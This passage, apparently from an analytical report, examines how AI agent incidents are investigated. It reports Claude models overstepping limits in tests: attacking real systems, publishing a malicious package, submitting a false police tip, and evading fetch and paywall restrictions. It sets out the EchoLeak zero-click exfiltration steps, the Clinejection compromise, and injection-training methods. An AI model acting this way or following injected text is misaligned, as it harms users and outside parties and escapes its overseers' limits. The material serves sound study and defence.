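The third step is the most open to challenge, because "design" usually suggests that someone intended or at least understood the result, and developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might together have caused the problem. The argument still holds if "design outcome"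 means only that the behaviour came from the developer's choices and that the developer can test for it and try to change it, but it does not show that anyone was careless.

Hospitals also select and train their nurses, so the contrast with people is a matter of degree. But a nurse brings abilities and habits that no hospital gave her, and the nurse on the next shift has different ones. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so a weakness to a certain kind of email is present in all of them, much as the confusing levers were in every B-17.

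A separate finding about the model is still useful, because models differ in how well they resist injections and a developer can act on the difference. An investigator who writes only "system failure" may leave the developer with nothing to work on.

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had injected any instructions. The test prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The Decoder reported that Anthropic classified the incidents as infrastructure and operational errors and argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

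In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this view, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from that run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly reasoned that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a failure of understanding than of observation, because the evidence was in the input and the model could interpret it correctly in isolation.

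Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the second finding led to work that closing the connection would not have prompted, including new pre-release tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, although it could not identify a single root cause.

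### Would another model have done the same?

The substitution test can help distinguish a weak model from a trap. Applied to an agent, the test is whether another competent model, given the same input and permissions, would have done the same.

To apply this test to the leak, an investigator would give several other models the full input from just before the file search, along with copies of the tools that cannot send anything outside. If most of them also try to send the file, the problem is mainly what the assistant could read and do, and changing the model would help little. If only the company's model does, the developer has something to fix, and the deployer has a reason to consider another supplier.

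"Competent" has to mean able to do the job. A model too weak to search the company's files will never leak one, so the investigator should first check that each model can find and send a document when the employee really asks for it. If the aim is to judge the deployer's choice of model, the investigator should compare that model with others that were available at the time.

Zscaler's test of the fake Python documentation page comes close to this procedure. Four of 26 models paid the attacker, which points towards weaknesses in those four, since the other 22 did not pay. But an attacker, unlike the B-17's levers, can adapt to the target by writing for a particular model, and the other models may resist only because the text was not aimed at them.

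If ten models make the same mistake, that is weaker evidence that the mistake was unavoidable than if ten separately trained pilots had made it, because developers use similar data and methods. And if every model fails, the weakness is common, which gives deployers a reason not to rely on any of them.

### What a replay can and cannot show

Investigators can come close to putting a model back in the situation it faced, with no memory of the incident, which they cannot do with a pilot after a crash. Running that situation many times lets them estimate how often the model makes the error, rather than relying on the outcome of a single incident.

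Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, that count is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. Someone who watched only one run would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

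Good behaviour can also be due to chance. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it acknowledged in its reasoning that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of the incident, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Replays can also test a suspected cause, because investigators can change one thing and run the model again. Anthropic edited Mythos 5's record to include a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in the input, but it stopped 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed the earlier reminder, which investigators could hardly have established from the original record alone.

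The method also works across models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference supports a finding about Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence of how the newer models would behave outside a test, because they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

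Anthropic lists other weaknesses. Simulated tool responses never perfectly match the originals. A run that starts halfway through may continue bad behaviour already in the record. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade.

Many investigators could not attempt such work. Ezell and colleagues point out that a faithful reconstruction needs the exact model version, the settings, the full inputs and sometimes the scaffolding code. Developers and deployers hold these and may delete logs after a short period. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

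Even a perfect replay gives only a failure rate, and someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Suppose a model obeys one hostile email in a hundred. If the attempts are independent, a company that receives a hundred such emails has a 63% chance that the model will obey at least one. That may be tolerable for an assistant that can only draft replies, but not for one that can send out any file in the company.

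### Three hard cases

Suppose the assistant notes in its reasoning that the email looks suspicious, then sends the file anyway. Ezell and colleagues raise this possibility about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant. The natural label is an error of decision. Sending the file would also breach almost any sensible specification, since a developer who wants a model to resist hostile instructions surely wants it to resist those it has flagged.

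If a person knowingly goes ahead, that suggests a violation rather than an honest mistake, and blame usually follows. That inference is unsafe for a model, because a suspicion written in its reasoning may have had little influence on its action. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Training such a model to write more warnings might change its behaviour very little.

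Suppose the attacker has taken over a finance director's mailbox and writes to an employee in the director's usual style, asking for a contract to go to the auditors at a new address. Nothing in the text distinguishes this from a real request. If the employee has told the assistant to deal with whatever colleagues need, sending the contract may be the best response to the information available. A competent model or human assistant might well do the same. The loss is real, but it is not an "agent error" in any sense, because no step of the processing went wrong.

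The answer changes if the employee asked only for a summary, because the assistant then had no reason to send anything, however convincing the email was. An investigator therefore has to establish what the user delegated before assessing how well the attacker disguised the message.

In the last case, the deployer requires confirmation. The assistant displays a request to send a file to a named address, and the employee clicks "approve". The approval does not correct the model's earlier step, because the model still proposed to send a confidential file on a stranger's instruction. But if the specification required only that the assistant never send a file without approval, the assistant met it.

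Calling this human error instead would repeat the mistake of stopping at the last person to act. The investigator should find out what the employee could see, including whether the screen showed that the address was outside the company and that the request came from an email. The substitution test applies here too. If most colleagues would have approved the same message on the same screen, the screen needs more attention than the employee.

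### Unintended actions without an attacker

"Agent error" may seem to fit better when nobody has manipulated the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of such cases, none involving an instruction planted by an outsider. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the cybersecurity incidents.

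According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a web form for tips about unsolved murders.

Under Anthropic's own category, Claude should not have submitted such a form, and this is a fair finding about the model. But the task also made the mistake easy, because the model's instructions were to invent something to do on whatever page came up, and the page was live. Ezell and colleagues would count both the instructions and the live page as contextual factors. This explanation fits the link-shortening cases less well, because the fetch tool had a limit and the model found a way around it.

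Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Without a rate, or a comparison with other models on the same pages, outsiders cannot tell whether Haiku 4.5 was unusually careless or most models would have done the same.

Anthropic's immediate response was to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It did this even though the software had blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested it. Some of the evaluations had deliberately used the live internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and they cannot run in that form during the suspension.

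## One incident analysed both ways: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches the mail, files, internal websites and chats that the employee can open, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal company data through Copilot by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

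The attack resembles the leak from the invented email assistant, except that Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in their case study *EchoLeak*. The data left through the display of Copilot's answer instead:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions, worded as a request to the employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the hostile email along with internal documents.
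3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information and writes an answer that includes a link to an outside image, with the information inside the link.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the outsider's server.
5. The answer does not mention the email, because the instructions told Copilot to leave it out.

The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, although the attack still required them to ask Copilot something.

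According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, considered the five months this took very slow. He said the delay was partly due to the time needed to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim published its research on 11 June 2025.

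### Whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the flaw before any customer was affected, and SC Media reported that Microsoft's disclosure also ruled out exploitation by real attackers. Ravia (2025) also reported no known victims in Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. EchoLeak was therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

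Whether EchoLeak counts as an incident depends on the definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts "near harm" events, so EchoLeak could qualify there. It would not be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, which requires actual harm.

Outsiders cannot easily check that nobody was harmed. A victim would probably have noticed nothing, since the answer concealed the email and, as Reddy and Gujral suggest, the only visible trace might have been a broken image. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence. A search of Microsoft's logs would be more reliable, but the company's statement to Fortune did not explain how it had checked.

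Sidhu and colleagues also point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. EchoLeak became public through the ordinary process for reporting software vulnerabilities, which suits a researcher with a reproducible attack better than an employee who notices one odd answer.

### A report on the agent's mistake

An investigator who took the person approach, and treated Copilot's model as the person, could write a very short report:

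> While answering an employee's question, Copilot retrieved an email from outside the company. The model treated instructions in the email as part of its task and wrote an answer that leaked confidential information. This happened because the model failed to distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's request. The developer should retrain the model on such emails, and Microsoft should adopt the new version once it resists them.

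All the findings are true, and the recommendation has merit. Every version of the attack needed the model to comply, so a model that ignored the email would have stopped them all. A more resistant model would also protect other products that use it, which a fix to Copilot would not.

But it is hard to train a model to resist this kind of attack. Aim's demonstration email never mentioned AI, and Ravia observes that its instructions could easily seem meant for the human recipient. Microsoft already had a classifier, a program that screens text for injections before the model receives it, but the email got past it. Ravia adds that developers of such classifiers have few good examples of real injections to train on. A retrained model would face much the same difficulty, because the wording was ordinary and only the sender and the user's request showed that something was wrong.

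The report also doesn't explain how an answer on an employee's screen could send anything to a stranger. Gruss called the problem a design flaw, because agents process trusted and untrusted text together, and thought the fix could lie in either the models or the applications around them. However, Gruss also compared the agent to someone very easy to manipulate, "a person that does everything he reads", which sounds like support for the person approach.

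### A report on the system

An investigator using CAST, Leveson's method, would start from the hazard of confidential information reaching an outsider. Two constraints should have prevented this. Text from outside the company should not determine what Copilot does with internal files, and nothing in Copilot's answers should leave the company unless someone decides to send it.

The classifier was Microsoft's main defence for the first constraint. Once an email had passed it, Copilot's search could put that email into the same input as internal files. Copilot's access rules limited it to what the employee could open. The employee could open both the email and the files, so the search broke no rule. Ravia argues that the rules should also have depended on where text came from, so that an outside email could not draw on internal data. Ravia calls this kind of breach an "LLM scope violation".

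OpenAI and Microsoft share responsibility at this level. OpenAI trained the underlying model, which Ravia identifies as GPT-4, and could have made it more resistant. Microsoft built the search and the classifier, and decided how much would depend on the model's resistance.

Microsoft had two defences for the second constraint. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. A content security policy also limited the sites from which the employee's browser would load images. The approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from an outside address on request. The browser complied with the policy by contacting the Teams service, which then passed the request on to the outside address.

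The filter failed. The policy and the Teams service each worked as designed, but together they let the data out, much as the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software destroyed it without either one breaking. Microsoft owned all three components, but Gruss's remark about finding the right teams suggests that no single group there was responsible for the whole route.

Copilot's references to its sources could have warned the employee that an outside email had influenced the answer. The attacker could suppress the reference with an instruction in the same email, so this safeguard worked only if the model had not been manipulated.

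It is less clear what the companies using Copilot could have done. Ravia states that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Windows Central reported Gruss as saying that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed, which implies that some other configuration was safer. Reddy and Gujral may explain the discrepancy, as they write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. If those options did not exist before the patches, only Microsoft could have imposed that restriction.

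Finally, Microsoft had an earlier warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to the company in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and put it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim found a similar route that needed no click. An investigator would ask what the first repair changed, and whether anyone at Microsoft then looked for other ways an answer could carry data out. The connection may have been less obvious to staff dealing with many unrelated reports than it is in hindsight.

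The case also shows a limit of the Swiss cheese model, in which the holes in successive defences line up by chance. Aim's researchers deliberately looked for a way past each defence in turn.

The investigator could recommend that Copilot leave outside mail out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. The investigator could also recommend that Microsoft restrict which addresses an answer can contact, including through Microsoft's own services, and that the scaffolding list an answer's sources without relying on the model. Reddy and Gujral assess eight possible measures. They expect three controls on outgoing web requests and a requirement for human approval to each stop the zero-click leak. They expect the other four to fail, including the use of tags to separate outside text within the prompt.

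Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their assessment is a reason to test the measures rather than a result. They are also inconsistent about whether limiting Copilot to internal sources by default would stop the leak. They assess that it would not, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

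### The two reports side by side

| | Report on the agent's mistake | Report on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | The model followed a stranger's instructions | Copilot combined outside mail with internal files, and its answers could send data out |
| Explanation | The model did not tell the email's instructions from the user's request | Access rules ignored where text came from, filters missed some wording and formatting, and an approved service relayed requests |
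| Who has to act | The model's developer, then Microsoft | Microsoft, and customers' administrators if they have a relevant setting |
| Recommendation | Retrain the model on similar emails | Separate outside mail from internal files, and restrict what an answer can contact |
| Benefit if it works | The model resists more such emails in every product that uses it | A fooled model cannot send data out by the routes that Microsoft has closed |
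| Remaining risk | An email that still succeeds can leak the same data | A fooled model can still mislead the employee, and Copilot is less useful for questions that need outside mail |
| How to check it | Measure the attack success rate on new emails | Assume the model has been fooled and try to get data out |

Microsoft could accept both recommendations. The repairs made public were on the system side. Reddy and Gujral describe a change that strips certain links and images from outside content before the model receives it, and Microsoft promised further layers of defence. Its statement to Fortune did not mention retraining the model.

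A change to the system can be as narrow as a round of retraining. After Microsoft corrects a filter to catch one more kind of link, an attacker can look for the next variation, just as they can after a developer trains a model to resist one more kind of email. Microsoft discovered problems in May, after its first attempt at a fix, which shows how hard it is to find every gap. Restricting which addresses an answer can contact does not depend on recognising the attack, but EchoLeak got round such a restriction through a service on the approved list.

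### The evidence an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak as a case study for their framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They could conclude from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had neither filtered out the hostile input nor caught the harmful output, and that an attacker could supply the context by placing a request in a mailbox. They could not fully determine how the scaffolding worked or which emails would have succeeded. They also could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

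Aim's account describes the defences in detail, but Aim was also working from outside Microsoft. Ravia acknowledges not knowing, for example, how Copilot's search engine represents the text it retrieves. Aim also sells protection against this type of attack, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem as widespread.

For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, reasoning traces, system documentation and change logs. Their wider framework adds information about tools, and each kind of information would answer a different question about the incident.

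- Activity logs record what goes into and comes out of each component. They would show whether the classifier examined the email and passed it, whether the scaffolding marked it as coming from outside, and what the link filter removed. Searching the logs of all customers would also be the best test of Microsoft's claim that nobody was affected.
- Reasoning traces (the model's written chain of thought) might show whether the model took the email for the employee's request or recognised a stranger's instruction and obeyed it.
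- System documentation would show whether Microsoft had ever required Copilot to keep outside mail apart from internal files. If it had, investigators should ask why the safeguard failed. If it had not, they should ask why nobody saw the need for one.
- Change logs would date the weakness and show what each repair altered. With them, an investigator could compare the 2024 fix with the fixes of April and May 2025, and judge whether the last one closed the route or only the version that Aim had demonstrated.
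- Tool information covers what each connected service can do and what access it needs. It would show whether the documentation for the Teams service disclosed that it could fetch outside addresses, and so whether the people who approved it could have known.

This list is mostly technical. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as registers of the risks a company has assumed, descriptions of its safeguards, and the procedures for approving a change or escalating a concern. A CAST investigator would need these to explain why Microsoft's decisions made sense at the time. The investigator could learn from logs that outside mail and internal files were in the same input, but not whether anyone had considered the danger and accepted it.

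Copilot's logs could contain the confidential mail an attacker wanted to steal, so Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs in incident reports and fuller ones for investigators on request. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic will agree to store no data by default for approved customers. Investigators may then lack the records they need to reconstruct a leak.

Reasoning traces need particular caution because they may misstate what led to an action. If the model wrote in a trace that the user wanted a compliance summary, that belief might have caused the leak, or it might be a plausible explanation for an action that the email's wording had already made likely. For EchoLeak, there may be no trace to recover, because GPT-4 does not normally write out its reasoning before it answers.

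Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide undesirable behaviour. An attacker might also influence the reasoning trace, since the EchoLeak email controlled what Copilot left out of its answer. Replaying the incident can expose such a gap. If changing one sentence of the email stops the leak but leaves the stated reasoning the same, the trace left out something that affected the outcome.

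### A 2026 incident with victims

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers added another agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes warning Cline on 1 January that an instruction in a report's title could let an attacker steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Cline gave no substantive reply to three further messages and acted only after Khan went public on 9 February. On 17 February, someone used a credential that was still valid to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' consent. That version remained available for about eight hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident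 1680* lists Cline's users among those harmed, although Cline called OpenClaw benign and reported no evidence that user data had been exposed. Khan could not confirm that the attacker got in through such an instruction but thought it the most obvious path, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker did.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) takes the system approach. It attributes the compromise to the agent's open access and ability to run commands, a store of temporary files shared between the agent's workflow and the release process, the unanswered warning, and a mistake in replacing the credentials. Staff had deleted the wrong credential, then checked a page that showed no active credentials because it did not list the exposed one. Cline removed the agent and stopped its release process from using the shared store. It also promised to respond faster to security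 reports and, according to The Hacker News (2026), changed how it publishes its software. Cline could also have faulted the model, because Claude ran the planted command in every one of Khan's tests on a copy of the project. But Cline controlled the agent's permissions and could not retrain Claude, so the system approach also matched the repairs it could make.

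## What retraining does to a model's resistance

Anthropic could retrain Claude, but Cline could not. A developer retrains a model by running it on examples of injected instructions and reinforcing the right response. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but leaves the scaffolding, tools and permissions around the model unchanged.

Developers measure the result as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure is usually much higher, because a scenario counts as a success for the attacker even if only one attempt in 100 works.

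### Ranking instructions by source

Much of this training teaches an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model ranks text by its source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Instructions from the companies behind the product rank above the user's messages, which rank above tool results such as emails and web pages. Each piece of text is labelled with its source. During training, the model is given texts that contradict each other and is rewarded for following the higher-ranking one. In one exercise, a high-ranking message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a lower-ranking message tries to extract it. A short program can check whether the PIN appears in the answer, so the exercise needs no human graders.

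An attacker normally cannot change the label, but can write text that seems to come from a different source. GPT-Red, the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues built, learned to write search results in the style of the target model's own reasoning. The target then continued as if it had reached those conclusions itself. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to $0.50 by adding false details that made its message look like an administrator's.

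### Training on pairs of answers

In preference training, a developer gives the model two answers to the same input and raises the probability of one relative to the other. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, explain how Meta-SecAlign, an earlier and widely studied defence, applies this to injections:

1. Take a user's request and the data that goes with it.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data.
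3. As the good answer, record what the original model writes when the data is clean.
4. As the bad answer, record what the original model writes when someone gives it the inserted instruction directly.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model, given the data with the insertion, becomes more likely to produce the good answer and less likely to produce the bad one.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the data contains a note with an instruction to give an anagram of "fire" as a final check. The program is the good answer and "rife" is the bad one.

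Training of this kind also has to keep the model useful, so it ties the model to a reference, normally the original model. Write P for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ for the probability that the original model gives to it. The training then minimises a loss:

A = log [ P(good answer | injected text) ÷ P₀(good answer | reference text) ]

B = log [ P(bad answer | injected text) ÷ P₀(bad answer | reference text) ]

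loss = −log σ( β × (A − B) )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. The loss shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the original model.

In Meta-SecAlign, the reference text is the injected text. Chen and colleagues see this as a flaw because the original model often obeys injections, so the training pulls the new model back towards obeying them. They start instead from an ideal model, which would ignore any injection and otherwise answer exactly as the original model does. No such model exists, but its answer to an injected text would be the original model's answer to the clean text, which a developer can compute. Their method, SecPO, therefore uses the clean text as the reference and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

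### Automated attackers

The quality of the attacks used in training matters as much as the training formula. Meta-SecAlign used a fixed template to insert instructions into its training examples. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, a model trained this way followed 2.2% of a fixed set of injections. An attacker who could make up to 800 attempts per task and revise the wording after each failure succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, compared with 81.3% against the same model without any defence.

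Security researchers call an attack of this kind adaptive, because the attacker revises it in response to how the defended system behaves. Developers have responded by using adaptive attackers in training. In December 2025, OpenAI described doing this for its Atlas browser agent. It trained a language model to write injections through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what has worked. Before settling on an attack, this model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against the best attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users.

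The announcement gives no success rates from before and after retraining. It does explain why a developer might find attacks before criminals do, since OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. Google DeepMind's results support this explanation. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker read the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model, the model resisted in 92% of scenarios, compared with 100% when they hid the reasoning.

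GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends the loop by training the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, as a real outsider might, and earns a reward if the injection works. A defender earns a reward for resisting the injection and also completing the user's task. Without the second condition, a model could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models. Chen and colleagues made a version for an 8-billion-parameter model that needed less computing power. It made up to 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each training example, and the run took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics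 processors.

### How far resistance has improved

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on four tests. The figures below are for the models with extended thinking on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from a public competition, 28 scenarios | 15 | 5.5% chance of a success | 2.0% chance of a success |
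| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 23 of 40 scenarios broken | 13 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks by professional testers | 10 per scenario | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The competition attacks are a hard set because all 1,130 in the benchmark had already worked against several models. In the coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and then attacked the new ones in the same scenarios, so its attacks weren't adapted to Opus 5's own weaknesses.

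Anthropic also ran the browser test with "auto mode", which adds one check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions. With auto mode on, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in only one against Opus 4.8, so the added checks account for most of Opus 5's result. The figures without safeguards show what the model contributes, although Claude Cowork, the product used for the test, always runs with at least the check on incoming text.

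Opus 5 is a different model from Opus 4.8, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training against injections. However, general ability does not explain the improvement well. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 failed in nine. But when the models controlled a computer through its screen, 2.25% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 0.82% against Mythos 5. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model that resists attacks in one kind of work will resist them in another.

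OpenAI reports large gains too. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios outside its training, less than 4% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a rise in resistance to indirect injections from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. (A better-known figure, OpenAI's "6x fewer failures" for GPT-5.6 Sol, is for direct injections, which the user types.)

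These tests use the same family of attackers that OpenAI trains its models against. GPT-5.6 did less well on other tests. OpenAI withheld some strong attacks, some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from its training. On these, Wallace and colleagues report resistance of between just over 50% and 89%, and note that grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%. On the 28-scenario benchmark, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly better than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it helped to build that benchmark. Even so, the gain nearly disappears on a test from outside OpenAI, so it may partly reflect familiarity with one style of attack.

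Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2.

### When the attacker gets stronger

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that a defence can score well against fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Nasr's team tested twelve published defences that had looked nearly perfect. The attacker used a language model to keep rewording its attacks, which typically raised the success rate from almost zero to over 90%. Not all twelve defences were retrained models, and some protected against jailbreaks.

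The models of late 2026 are harder to manipulate. To find out whether they had really learned to rank instructions, Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a set of blood-pressure and heart-rate readings. The scenarios use harmless actions because a model might refuse a harmful one after recognising the harm, even if it has taken a stranger's instruction as genuine. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

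The attacker was 16 copies of a language model, working in eight teams that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted the first 150 attempts, with Google's defences outside the model switched off.

| Model under attack | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
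|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

A developer that tested Argon only against the three Flash models would have found no weakness. Against copies of itself, Argon gave way in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when the attacking copies were allowed all 320 attempts. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted Argon's first 150 attempts in at most 5% of scenarios.

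Kurakin and colleagues conclude that resistance falls as attackers become more capable. Their data support this, but most of the fall comes from a single attacker, Argon. The three Flash models differ little from one another as attackers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scores more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on a test of hacking skill, still failed against Argon in about 97% of scenarios. Argon may be the only attacker above some threshold of ability, or it may be unusually good at attacking models like itself.

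Because the goals were harmless, these figures also do not estimate how often an agent would leak a file. In a separate trial on AgentDojo, where the goals are malicious, a version of the attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The target was the much weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's outside defences on, and the attacker had only 25 attempts per scenario.

### Whether the training carries over to new attacks

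A developer can train only on the attacks it has, so the value of retraining depends on how the model handles others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a discouraging experiment from June. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks and attacks from an automated attacker, then tested it on kinds it had not seen. The success rate of one of these new kinds of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

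The training attacks were the cause. The automated attacker had found two formats that worked, and because it earned rewards only for success, it kept producing variations of them. The model learned to resist those formats. Generating more examples would have helped only if they were more varied.

The training partly worked. The average success rate across all the unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an attacker that searched for new wording fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. But the model also completed fewer tasks when no attack was present, down from 61.9% to 49.5%.

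He et al. then trained the model to write, before each action, whether that action followed from the user's request. An attacker cannot change that request by rewording an injection. After this training, unfamiliar fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the searching attacker 27.5%. Their full method also rewards the automated attacker for finding attacks that differ in kind from its earlier ones, and it kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, so one case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

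SecPO's October results are better still. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with their formula and a stored set of strong injections. Their model failed in 7 of 80 tasks (8.8%) within 800 attempts on the AgentDojo test, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The training examples were ordinary requests with a piece of text attached, and none involved an agent using tools. The attack method in the test was also new to the model. The resistance carried over to instructions inside images. An adaptive attacker with up to 1,600 attempts broke the undefended model in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the goal, and never broke the retrained one.

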